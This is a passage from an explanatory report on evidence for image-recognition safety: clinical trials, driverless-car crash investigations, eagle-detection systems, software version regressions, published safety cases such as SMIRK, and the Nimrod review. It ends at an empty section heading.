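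Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* presents the same result as 12% fewer interval cancers (82 against 93). The reduction may be real, but the confidence interval also includes no change. If the ratio stayed at 0.88, a trial would need about 570,000 women to rule out no change.

Sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening found, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, a statistically significant difference. Most of the rise came from the extra detections, since with 6.4 detected cancers per 1,000, sensitivity would have reached about 78% even if interval cancers had not fallen. Radiologists correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups, so the extra detections did not come with more false alarms.

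Interval cancers are also an insensitive measure of reading errors. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, studied the screening mammograms of 119 interval cancers from a Swiss programme. Radiologists could find no sign of cancer in 82 of them, even in retrospect. If the Swedish cases were similar, only about 29 of the 93 interval cancers in the group without AI were visible on the mammogram. A classifier that helped radiologists halve those misses would reduce interval cancers by only 16%.

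A safety case could cite MASAI for the claim that this way of reading mammograms is not much worse than having two radiologists read them, and is probably better. The trial can't support a claim about the classifier alone, because a cancer that Transpara scored low but the one remaining radiologist spotted still counted as a success. A hospital that wanted to remove that radiologist would need new evidence.

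### Eye clinics in Thailand

Google's classifier for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, had matched specialists on stored images before nurses in Thailand began to use it. Emma Beede and colleagues at Google observed its use in 11 clinics and published their findings in 2020. In the first six months, the system rejected 393 of 1,838 images (21%) as ungradable. The nurses needed a dark room to widen patients' pupils and get a clear photograph, but few of the clinics had one.

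Google had set the system to reject poor images because a wrong grade could lead to someone losing their sight. The rejection was a runtime monitor, and referral to a specialist was its fallback. Patients with healthy eyes might therefore have to travel to another hospital and lose a day's work.

Observers in a clinic can discover problems nobody thought to test for, such as poor lighting, but without a comparison group they can't tell whether patients ended up better or worse off. In 2022, Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues published a larger study of about 7,600 Thai patients that measured accuracy in use. The system identified 91% of the cases that threatened sight, compared with 85% for retina specialists. This accuracy is compatible with the problems observers find, because a classifier can be accurate on the images it accepts and still reject too many.

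### Two accidents with driverless cars

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The Volvo SUV had cameras, radar and lidar, and its operator was supposed to watch the road. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the recorded data to reconstruct how the software classified her.

| Seconds before impact | Category | Predicted path |
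|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the neighbouring lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane |

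The software tracked her until the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Whenever it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it had no record that she was moving sideways. When the classification stayed the same for a moment, the software assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow that lane. It therefore kept predicting that she would stay out of the SUV's path.

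Uber limited the software's braking to 7 m/s² and also limited how quickly braking could increase. Within those limits, an SUV travelling at 44.6 mph needs about 42 metres to stop. It covers that distance in 2.1 seconds, so a correct prediction 2.6 seconds before impact would have been early enough. The software recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, when it was too late to stop. It then delayed braking for a full second, as Uber had designed it to do to avoid false alarms. After that it planned only a gradual slowdown, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard when that would only make a collision less severe.

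The other safeguards also failed. Volvo's own emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the companies thought the two systems would interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. The braking system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed ideal sensors. The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone and spent 34% of the driving time looking down. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

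No trial or crash rate could have provided this much detail about a cause. A test that checked only whether the system detected an object would have counted nearly the whole encounter as a success. The changing categories were dangerous mainly because ordinary code discarded the tracking history at each change, and Uber later changed that code. According to Fortune (2019), the company told the NTSB that its new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This is reasonable evidence that Uber had removed the fault, but its engineers already knew which encounter the software had to handle.

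An investigation can't show how often such an accident will happen. Uber's test fleet had already driven this route about 50,000 times, but nobody knows on how many of those trips a person crossed the road away from a crosswalk.

In October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco after a human driver had hit her and thrown her into its path. The Cruise car stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over to the side of the road. Engineers from Exponent, a consultancy that analysed the accident for Cruise, found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. One of the cameras showed the woman's legs, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them.

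Few developers would have thought to include images of a person underneath the car in a test set. When Cruise recalled its 950 cars, it estimated that without a software update, a crash with a similar risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. The company later admitted submitting a false report to influence the federal investigation. Anyone who uses accident reports as evidence in a safety case therefore has to consider who wrote them.

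### Teslas in poor visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) relies on cameras alone and needs a driver to supervise it. Its runtime monitor should recognise when glare, fog or dust has degraded the images and warn the driver. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), a summary from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, lists nine crashes, one fatal, in which the monitor may have failed. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system either didn't detect the poor visibility or warned the driver only immediately before impact. In some, it also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

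In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles. In a July letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asked Tesla for the mileage in each driving mode and how far away its cameras can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. NHTSA gave Tesla until 23 September to complete its answers to eight of the questions (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). According to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, written after a crash on 13 October, the investigation was still in progress.

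To calculate a failure rate from the nine crashes, engineers would need to know how many miles the cars drove in fog or into low sun, as well as their total mileage. The count may also be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying such crashes uniformly.

Public crash reports leave out much of what a safety engineer needs. UA.News' *Tesla confirms Autopilot or FSD activity in fatal Florida crash* reports that Tesla confirmed one of its driver-assistance systems was active in a crash on 30 September 2026. Tesla withheld what had happened, which software version the car had, and whether the road met the system's operating conditions, on the grounds that these details were confidential. Some reports also appear late. According to UA.News' *Tesla crashes into truck in Florida, killing three*, the report on a 31 May crash was among the September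 filings. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, also question how much the public can learn from the redacted federal records.

The reports can also exaggerate the danger, because a manufacturer has to report a crash if the system was active at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, even if it did not contribute to the crash. Drivers' accounts are no more conclusive. In the October crash, a Tesla hit a parked police car in California. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD engaged, but they had not confirmed that it was active. If he was right, the monitors for drivers' attention and for visibility may both have failed.

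NHTSA also investigates unexpected braking. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the agency closed a four-year-old inquiry into sudden deceleration because the demonstrated hazard to drivers was low. A railway couldn't apply that conclusion to its own false stops, which carry the different dangers described earlier.

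### Waymo's crash rate

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. In a peer-reviewed study from 2025, Kusano and colleagues, who work for Waymo, compared its crash rate over 56.7 million miles without a human driver with the rate for human drivers in the same cities. They adjusted the human rate for the streets where Waymo's cars drive and for crashes not reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections (95% confidence interval: 87% to 99%). They also had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury, but this figure is less precise because there were so few of these crashes.

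The comparison provides almost no evidence about deaths. Human driving results in about one death per 100 million miles, and a fleet with the same death rate would have a 57% chance of driving 56.7 million miles without one.

Waymo's employees did the analysis, and the baseline relies on an estimate of unreported crashes, so there is good reason for an independent check. Still, an error in the baseline would have to be enormous to explain a 96% difference. The cars also met real pedestrians, roadworks and low sun as often as these occur on the streets Waymo serves. The crash record is therefore much better evidence than any test set could provide that the whole car injures fewer people on those streets than human drivers do. It is weak evidence about the image classifier, because the cars also have lidar and radar, and the crash rate doesn't show how many of the classifier's misses those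 sensors caught.

A good crash rate can also hide a specific fault. Waymo's cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses that had their red lights flashing or their stop arms out. A car that does this usually hits nobody, so the fault barely affects crash statistics, but a child may eventually step out from behind the bus. Anews' *US safety regulator opens probe following reports of burn injuries* (2026) also covers NHTSA's response to the school-bus violations. Waymo reported that it had updated the affected cars by 17 November 2025, and it filed a recall the following month. Most of the incidents in NHTSA's earlier investigation happened after the update. In November 2026, the regulator opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the remedy was adequate and why the violations continued. Until it establishes the cause, engineers can't assume that the cars failed to recognise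 the lights, since a car can also recognise them and wrongly decide that it may pass.

### Eagles and wind turbines

Some wind farms use cameras to protect eagles. When the cameras detect a flying bird and a classifier labels it an eagle, the system slows any turbine that the bird might hit. In a 2018 test of one such system, IdentiFlight, McClure and colleagues found that it classified 9 of 149 eagles as other birds (6%) and 287 of 1,013 other birds as eagles (28%). A turbine can kill an eagle that the system misclassifies, and slowing turbines for other birds wastes electricity.

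These error rates don't determine how many eagles the system saves. A turbine may slow down too late for an eagle that the classifier recognised, while an eagle that it misclassified may fly past unharmed. In 2021, McClure and colleagues therefore compared deaths at a Wyoming wind farm before and after it installed the system, and used a second wind farm without the system as a control. Deaths fell by 63% at the first site and rose by 113% at the second. Together these changes give

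$$1 - \frac{1 - 0.63}{1 + 1.13} \approx 0.83,$$

close to the 82% reduction that the team published.

That figure would have been only 63% if deaths at the control site had stayed level. Using the control in this way is reasonable if the same weather, prey and eagle numbers affected both sites. But with only one site of each kind, a local change at either could look like an effect of the cameras. Huso and Dalthorp reanalysed the data in 2023 and found little evidence that the system had reduced eagle deaths. McClure and colleagues replied that the reanalysis had ignored relevant data and included inappropriate observations.

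The dispute leaves the benefit uncertain, although the system may well work. A wind farm operator could test it more convincingly by switching it on and off at random for different turbines and weeks. The operator would have to accept that some eagles might die while the system was off, and because deaths are few, the experiment could take years. Researchers also have to allow for carcasses that scavengers remove before searchers arrive.

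### When the software changes

Field records take years to collect, and by then the developers have usually changed the software. The fleet of 100 chemical trains has about 500 encounters a year. If the railway retrains its classifier every year, each version has only about 500 encounters. If a version misses none of them, the railway can conclude with 95% confidence only that its miss rate is below about 0.6%, which is 60 times the limit of one in 10,000.

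MASAI already has this problem. The trial enrolled its last participants in December 2022, and version 2.1 of Transpara became available in December 2024. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran versions 1.7 and 2.1 on 117,709 stored examinations from Norway in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. The table shows how many of the 937 known cancers each version gave the highest risk score, 10.

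| Cancers | Total | Both versions | Only the old version | Only the new version | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found at screening | 737 | 631 | 11 | 58 | 37 |
| Interval cancers | 200 | 66 | 24 | 23 | 87 |

The new version is better on average. Its AUC for all the cancers rose from 0.908 to 0.928, and the share of cancers found at screening that received the highest score rose from 87.1% to 93.5%. The number of interval cancers with the highest score hardly changed (90 and 89), but 47 moved into or out of that category. Altogether, 35 cancers lost their highest score, and under MASAI's arrangement they would have gone to one radiologist instead of two.

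The update also gave the highest score to more of the healthy women whom radiologists had recalled (963 of 3,071, up from 774). A hospital that kept the same threshold would send about 5% more examinations to two radiologists. Larsen and colleagues could not measure how radiologists would respond to the new scores, because radiologists had originally read the examinations without either version.

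The relevant quantity for a safety case is the probability that the new version misses an obstacle that the old version would have reported. The miss rate can't rise by more than this probability, by the same reasoning as for simulated and real encounters. In the Norwegian data, the corresponding figure is 35 of 937 cancers, or 3.7%, even though the new version is better overall. So a developer can't show that the old evidence still holds by reporting only that average performance has improved. NHTSA seems to have a similar concern about Tesla. In its July letter, the agency asks for comparisons between versions and for Tesla's definition of "regressions", a term the company often uses in internal documents about system performance.

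A railway can recover much of its earlier evidence if it stores the images. Suppose it has recorded 30,000 representative encounters and knows what was on the track in each. It can run every new version on all of them in a few hours, and a version that reports every obstacle in time has passed the numerical test itself. The railway would have to keep these recordings out of training, even though they include its rarest and most useful images. Using them to choose among many candidate versions would also raise the problem of lucky passes described earlier.

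Stored images can't replace a record of the whole system. If new software makes a car brake earlier, the driver behind reacts differently and the camera's next images change, so the old recording doesn't show what would have happened. Uber's estimate for Tempe and Tesla's estimate that an update to its monitor might have affected three of the nine crashes both have this limitation. Stored encounters also include only the obstacles that somebody noticed, which is the same problem as missing labels in test sets.

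## Published safety cases for networks that interpret images

Before a system enters service, its developers have to combine their evidence into one argument, the safety case. Most of the published safety cases for image networks come from researchers, and many are incomplete. The most complete is for a car that exists only in a simulator.

### SMIRK, an emergency brake for pedestrians

A Swedish consortium of research institutes and companies developed SMIRK, an open-source emergency braking system. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues apply all six stages of AMLAS to it and publish the whole argument. When radar detects an object on a collision course less than four seconds away, an object detector processes the camera image, and the car brakes at full power if the detector finds a pedestrian. The operational design domain is deliberately tiny: a single-lane rural road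 in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian, who must be upright.

The team identified two hazards. SMIRK may miss a pedestrian, which can be fatal, although the driver can still brake. It may also brake for something that isn't a pedestrian ("ghost braking"), which can also be fatal and which the driver cannot counteract. The safety case's top claim is that the pedestrian recognition component satisfies its share of the system's safety requirements in the operational design domain. The team assumes those requirements are correct and cites the hazard analysis as grounds.

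The requirements include numerical limits for the detector. The 93% in the table below comes from the AMLAS guidance, where it was only an illustration. Borg and colleagues checked in simulation that SMIRK worked well enough with this figure, but they didn't derive it from a tolerable rate of deaths.

The simulator offers eight human figures. The developers trained the detector on three, used two for internal tests, and reserved a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker for the final verification. Engineers from a consortium company that had not developed the network ran this verification on 208,884 images. A detection counted as correct if the area shared by the predicted and true boxes was at least half of the area they covered together. A box that was much too small therefore counted as a false detection even if a person was there.

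| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | Detector with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians detected within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% as specified, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The percentages in the first row are too low because the team divided by all the images, including those without a pedestrian. In the images with a pedestrian, the detector found 99.9% of the pedestrians on its own and 98.0% with the monitor.

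SMIRK cannot meet the limit on false detections without its monitor. The developers set the detector's threshold to meet this limit on their own data, where the only decoy was a cylinder, but the verification images contained cubes and pyramids. The monitor is an autoencoder, a network that compresses the part of the image inside the detector's box into 1,024 numbers and then reconstructs that part from the numbers. It reconstructs familiar objects well, so a large error suggests an unfamiliar one. When the error is large, SMIRK leaves the braking to the driver.

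Within 80 metres, the monitor cut false detections from 330 to 23 and rejected every cube and pyramid. But it raised misses from 210 to 2,972, so SMIRK lost nine correct detections for each false one it avoided. With the monitor, SMIRK had two or more misses in 2.3% of sequences. This exceeds the 1% limit in the team's specification, but is within the 3% limit used in the results table.

The published tables also show that the monitor rejected 2,762 detections, all within 50 metres. Of these, 2,546 were of the construction worker, or about 9% of the images of him at that range. The autoencoder was trained on images of three people in casual or business clothes, which probably explains why the monitor rejected him. Borg and colleagues discuss the lower accuracy for children at length, but not this result. The rejections matter because SMIRK continues to reject any object that the monitor has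 rejected once. If the detector misses someone, it can still detect them in the next image a tenth of a second later, but a wrong rejection can keep SMIRK from braking for the whole encounter.

The team then tested the complete system in 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians, chosen to cover every pair of conditions. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the other two, a pedestrian 20 metres away ran towards the car, which hit them at almost its full speed of 16 m/s. SMIRK also ignored the decoys in 13 further scenarios. It passed again when the team made small random changes to all 38 scenarios.

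Even if the 25 encounters were a random sample, they would show with 95% confidence only that SMIRK fails to brake in fewer than about 11% of encounters. Eight of the runs, including the random variations, featured the construction worker. If the monitor disabled the brake in 9% of encounters with him, SMIRK would still have a 47% chance of passing all eight.

One claim in the argument is that the test platform represents the platform SMIRK will run on. This is easy to support because both are the same simulator, but it would be one of the hardest claims to support for a real car. The simulated pedestrians all have the same radar signature, and the only objects beside the road are those the team placed there. Borg and colleagues warn against using SMIRK in a real vehicle.

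### Retinal scans at an eye hospital

*Perspectives on Assurance Case Development for Retinal Disease Diagnosis using Deep Learning* (Picardi and Habli, 2019), from the University of York, presents an assurance case for a system that reads three-dimensional scans of the retina. One network divides the scan into types of tissue, and another uses the resulting map to identify diseases and suggest one of four referrals. The argument is based on results that De Fauw and colleagues published in 2018. Picardi and Habli don't name a hazard, and they state that their case doesn't directly address patient safety. The obvious hazard is that someone who needs urgent treatment waits too long for it.

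The top claim for the segmentation network is that it creates detailed tissue maps that people can interpret. The top claim for the classification network is that it performs at least as well as experts, so its requirement is a comparison with four retina specialists and four optometrists, with no fixed limit on misses.

On 997 test cases, the classifier matched the two best specialists and outperformed the other six experts when everyone used only the scans. When the experts also had clinical notes and photographs of the retina, the classifier matched the best five and outperformed the other three. The AUC for urgent referrals was 99.21% with one make of scanner and 99.93% with another. Picardi and Habli cite these figures as evidence that the tissue maps don't depend on the scanner, although the figures measure the combined performance of the two networks.

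An AUC also doesn't show how many urgent cases the system would miss at the threshold a hospital chose. The test set for the second scanner had only 116 scans. Even if all of them had been urgent and the system had missed none, the hospital could be 95% confident only that the miss rate was below about 2.5%.

Picardi and Habli mark as undeveloped the claim that clinicians can readily view the tissue map. The map is supposed to help clinicians understand the basis for a referral, but nobody had established how well this worked or whether clinicians accepted it. Picardi and Habli also limit their claims to Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, which supplied the data. This is sensible because networks often lose accuracy at a new hospital.

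### Road signs and runway signs

Agarwal, Dorociak and Rettberg (2021), in *On Safety Assurance Case for Deep Learning Based Image Classification*, consider a car that misreads a traffic sign. Agarwal and Dorociak worked at the car parts supplier HELLA. The argument they discuss has to show that developers implemented the sign-reading function appropriately, and they say it can't rest on overall accuracy. They examine how similar the signs are and rate how vulnerable the classifier is to each confusion. They combine this rating with the severity of the consequences and require stronger evidence against the riskier confusions.

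With 43 kinds of sign there are 1,806 possible confusions, so developers need a way to decide which to examine most closely. Reading a 40 mph sign as 70 would rank high because the two signs look alike and the mistake is dangerous. Agarwal and colleagues propose a method but set no numerical limit. The ranking depends on the assumption that similar signs are the ones the network confuses, which developers would have to check against its actual errors. It doesn't cover signs that the network fails to detect.

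Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, derives a numerical limit for an aircraft camera system that looks for "No Entry" signs during taxiing and alerts the crew if they approach a restricted area. The hazard is that the system fails to alert an unaware crew, who may then enter a taxiway from the wrong end or leave the taxiway for a road. Pai's requirements would be one part of a safety case, supporting the claim that the learned component meets its share of the aircraft's safety target.

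Aviation guidelines don't assign failure probabilities to ordinary software, but Pai expects regulators to require them for learned components. A trained network always gives the same output for the same image, so its failure probability depends on how often it receives images it gets wrong.

Pai treats the loss of the alert as a minor failure because the pilot is still the main safeguard. Regulators accept minor failures at a rate of up to $10^{-3}$ per flight hour. An earlier fault tree allocated $4 \times 10^{-4}$ per flight to missed signs. Pai halves this to $2 \times 10^{-4}$ because an average flight passes two signs. If this is the limit for each sign, engineers would need about 15,000 encounters without a miss to confirm it with 95% confidence.

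The next step is to convert the limit into a requirement on images. The aircraft taxis at up to 15.4 m/s, the pilot takes three seconds to react, and the brakes slow the aircraft at up to 6 m/s², so it needs about 66 metres to stop. If the system starts looking for the sign from 85 metres away, the network has about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, to examine 12 images. Separate code then confirms the sign if the network has detected it in enough of the 12.

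If the code requires six detections and the network's errors in different images are independent, a network that detects the sign in 90% of images would miss about one sign in 20,000, which is well within the limit. But the errors probably aren't independent, as with the train's camera, so engineers would have to measure the miss rate over whole encounters.

Pai assumes that the camera works normally and leaves the system's automatic braking out of the analysis. The limit also depends on the pilot keeping a lookout. If an airline relied on the system instead, a missed sign would probably no longer count as a minor failure, and the limit would be stricter.

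### Obstacle detection for driverless trains

Thomas and Conrad (2025), in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, discuss how to build a safety case for a system like the one on the chemical train. The hazards are failing to recognise a dangerous object in the train's path, failing to recognise a person who is in its path or close enough for the passing train to pull them in, and unjustified emergency braking. The overall claim would be that the whole perception system is safe enough, because Thomas and Conrad doubt that developers can show this for a network alone.

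The numerical target cited is from the research project safe.trAIn, which considers a 1% probability of failure on demand appropriate. About 300 encounters without a miss would be enough to support this target, but the target allows 100 times as many misses as the chemical train's limit of one in 10,000.

A railway could instead require the system to match human drivers, but the published figures for drivers imply different targets. A simple assumption of one human error per 1,000 hours leads to demanding targets. A study that Thomas and Conrad cite found that drivers can avoid only 30% of collisions even in good visibility, because they have little chance to see an obstacle and react in time. By that standard, a system that avoided 31% would be better than a driver.

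Thomas and Conrad also explain why code coverage, the share of a program's code that tests have run, fails as a measure for networks. In ordinary software, low coverage matters because untested code may hide faults. A network performs nearly the same sequence of calculations for every image, so a single random image can run most of the code. They suggest dividing the operational design domain into many small sets of conditions and testing the required behaviour in each. Testing 200 such sets separately against the 1% target would take about 60,000 encounters.

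Thomas and Conrad expect these measures to give a network only a low level of safety integrity. They would therefore add conventional image processing, voting among dissimilar networks, and checks against maps. The Bremen design for a freight train takes a similar approach, so the same doubt applies about whether its components would miss the same things. Thomas and Conrad describe possible approaches and don't present test results for a particular train.

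### Self-driving cars and spoken instructions

Some newer cars use an end-to-end model, a network that turns sensor data directly into driving commands or a planned path. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), at the University of Warwick and the self-driving company Wayve, developed a template for such cars' safety cases in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*. They built it around the top claim that the vehicle is acceptably safe, rather than around a particular hazard. They then replace this claim with the more concrete one that the vehicle meets all its requirements. A side claim is that the requirements are complete and correct.

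Chen and colleagues then divide the argument by stages of work, from gathering requirements to updating cars on the road. Each of the 15 stages has six factors: people, tools, methods, materials (such as datasets and test results), the organisation, and measurement. This produces up to 90 claims. They also want developers to record defeaters for these claims.

A list like this can show that nobody has checked, for example, the training of the people who design the tests. But the template doesn't include a limit on how often the car may fail to brake for a pedestrian. Its users have to supply that limit and the test results. The side claim that the requirements are complete is also as hard to support as it was for a single classifier.

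Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) wrote a safety case for SimLingo, a vision-language-action model, in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*. SimLingo receives camera images and instructions in ordinary language, and outputs driving actions and a commentary on them. The main hazard they consider is that the car obeys a dangerous instruction, for example by reversing into a pedestrian because a passenger told it to reverse. The top claim is that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use, and its context restricts the claim to the driving simulator CARLA.

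The requirements include processing camera information properly, rejecting dangerous instructions and accepting safe ones. Yu and colleagues divide the claims about instructions by situation, including intersections, lane changes and reversing. They justify accepting safe instructions partly on the grounds that it avoids penalty points in the simulator. Avoiding penalties should improve the score, but it doesn't by itself show that anyone is safer. They set no numerical target and report no test results.

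The argument has a single goal for camera perception, although its claims about instructions depend on perception. The instruction "Turn left" is safe on an empty road but dangerous if a cyclist is alongside. If the model fails to recognise the cyclist, it has no basis for rejecting the instruction. Yu and colleagues list inconsistent perception and uncertainty among the subjects for future patterns.

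### Targets, evidence and reviewers

| System | Numerical target | Basis for the target | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMIRK | Several limits, such as 93% of pedestrians detected | AMLAS example and earlier research | Meets all the limits in simulation except the one on sequences as specified |
| Retinal scans | Performance at least equal to experts | Eight clinicians | Met on one hospital's data |
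| Traffic signs | None | Not applicable | Method for ranking confusions |
| Runway signs | $2 \times 10^{-4}$ per flight | Aviation severity rules and a fault tree | Derivation of requirements |
| Driverless trains | 1% failure on demand | Risk analysis | Discussion of possible measures |
| Warwick and Wayve template | None in the template | Not applicable | Structure for collecting evidence |
| SimLingo | None | Not applicable | Argument without test results |

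No case in the table has both targets derived from a tolerable risk and measurements showing that the network meets them. The targets for trains and runway signs come from a risk analysis, but neither paper aims to show that a network meets them. SMIRK and the retinal system have test results, but their targets don't come from a tolerable rate of harm. SMIRK comes closest to a complete argument, and readers can find its weaknesses only because the team published so much detail.

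All seven are research publications, and no regulator or independent safety assessor appears to have assessed any of them. SMIRK's reviewers were journal referees and participants in project workshops. The separate team that verified its network belonged to the same consortium. Picardi and Habli doubt whether regulators are ready to appraise evidence about learned components.

Companies may have better cases that they keep confidential. Borg and colleagues found that their industrial partners were very reluctant to be named anywhere that might suggest liability, and reported that legal discussions can completely stall such projects. Published cases are therefore a poor guide to best practice in industry, but outsiders can't check the confidential ones.

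### Driving without a perception output

The SMIRK team can compare each predicted box with the pedestrian's true position and count the misses. An end-to-end model may not output any boxes. If it doesn't slow down for a pedestrian, it may have failed to recognise them or predicted that they would stop at the kerb. Because the model has no separate classifier, engineers can't count classification misses or rank confusions between categories as Agarwal and colleagues propose.

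The first part of the method still works for an end-to-end model. Engineers can derive a limit from the tolerable rate of collisions, but it now applies to the probability that the whole car fails to avoid a pedestrian in an encounter. The number of test encounters stays the same. A fleet's crash rate is as informative for an end-to-end model as for a car with separate perception software.

But such tests are harder to run, because stored images can't show the effects of the car's own steering and braking. Engineers would need a simulator or real roads for most of the encounters. The problem is smaller for a train, because the rails fix its path. An end-to-end model that only decides when to brake could still run on recorded journeys, since the recording remains valid until the train should start to brake.

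The AMLAS stages can also apply to the whole driving model, but their content would be different. A label such as "pedestrian" is either right or wrong, while several speeds and paths may be safe in the same scene. The safety requirement changes from recognising a person at a stated distance to something close to driving safely, which is as hard to specify as what a person looks like. Chen and colleagues' template helps organise the evidence for such a requirement, but a failure rate can't be worked out from claims about staff, tools and methods.

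Developers can restore some visibility by training the model to output boxes around objects as well as driving commands. The retinal system similarly produces a tissue map that clinicians can inspect before they accept a referral. Its classifier receives only that map, so an error in the map directly affects the referral. The driving model's commands, however, may depend on internal values other than the boxes. The model could draw a correct box around a pedestrian and still drive on, or brake for a pedestrian it hadn't marked.

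SimLingo's commentary has the same limitation. A sentence such as "I am slowing down for the pedestrian" is another output of the model, and it may not describe what caused the car to slow down. Engineers could test this by removing the pedestrian from a simulated scene and checking whether the commentary and the braking change. If the car brakes anyway, perhaps because it has learned to slow down at every crossing, the commentary is no evidence that it would brake for a pedestrian elsewhere.

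## Reviews, experiments and surveys on safety cases themselves

Writing a safety case can make a system safer if it leads engineers to a hazard they would otherwise have overlooked. If it doesn't, the case may only record what they already believed. The best-known example of this is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. The Nimrod had no neural network, but people writing a safety case for a railway's image classifier could make most of the same mistakes.

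### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had leaked onto a very hot pipe in a part of the fuselage that the crew couldn't reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the loss and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. *Normalisation of Deviance*, in the London Review of Books, quotes him as saying that the aircraft's safety case took nearly four years to produce, cost more than £400,000 and missed the key dangers.

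Haddon-Cave gave more detail in a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017). The aircraft's manufacturers wrote the entire case. Nobody at the base that flew and maintained the Nimrods took part, and very few people there knew that the case existed. Those responsible signed it off during a slide presentation, although 40% of the risks, including the fatal one, had not been properly resolved.

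According to the review's summary in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, the people involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. A long record without a fire does put an upper limit on the expected rate of fires, just as a test without misses limits the miss rate. But the aircraft were ageing and the RAF had begun to use them more heavily, so the record came from a different operational profile. The summary also concludes that a proper safety case would have prevented the loss. This judgement is made in hindsight but is fairly strong, because the fatal risk was among the items left open and somebody only had to follow it up.

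Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases", so that the people writing them would look for risks instead of assuming safety. He recommended that the armed forces write them in-house, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the equipment, and keep them short, accessible and in proportion to the risks. The government accepted almost all of his 84 recommendations, as he recalled in the UK Judiciary's *"Piper 25" Oil & Gas UK Conference*. The Military Aviation Authority's *MASSC*, a later manual on safety cases for military aircraft, has a chapter on the pitfalls.

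Many of the criticisms were old. Haddon-Cave points out that Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash had already found safety cases that were bureaucratic, relied too much on outside consultants, and aimed mainly to satisfy regulations. Auditors checked the paperwork but seldom asked whether the case itself was adequate. Publishing a list of pitfalls is evidently not enough to prevent them.

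The advice to write the safety case in-house is harder to follow for a classifier, because the supplier has the training data and the development log. But a railway's drivers and track workers know where people cross the line and which signal posts look like people at dusk, so the railway needs its own staff to examine the hazards and the test conditions even if the supplier writes most of the argument about the network.

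### Whether safety cases prevent accidents

The Nimrod inquiry shows that a bad safety case can leave a fatal hazard in place, but it can't show how often safety cases fail or how many accidents good ones have prevented. Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, defends safety cases against a critic who relied heavily on the Nimrod example, but accepts that there is no rigorous evidence of how effective they are. Such evidence is hard to get because major accidents are rare and many other things affect how often they happen.

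Comparing accident rates before and after an industry adopts safety cases would not show whether safety cases reduce accidents either. Industries have often adopted them after a disaster, when they also replaced equipment, changed managers and inspected more often. Accidents would probably have become less frequent for a while anyway, since a more ordinary year tends to follow an unusually bad one.

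NASA sponsored two reports on assurance cases, a category that includes safety cases as well as arguments about security and reliability. Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2015) described twelve uses of assurance cases and reviewed methods for evaluating them. In *Understanding what it means for assurance cases to "work"* (2017), the same researchers considered what it would mean for such a case to succeed and collected the benefits that proponents claim. Researchers can use this list to decide what to test. For example, if a diagram is supposed to help reviewers find gaps, an experiment can measure how many gaps they find with and without the diagram. But researchers have tested few such claims, and Sujan and colleagues (2016) cite studies that found a lack of evidence for safety cases as a tool of regulatory oversight.

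### What engineers say they do

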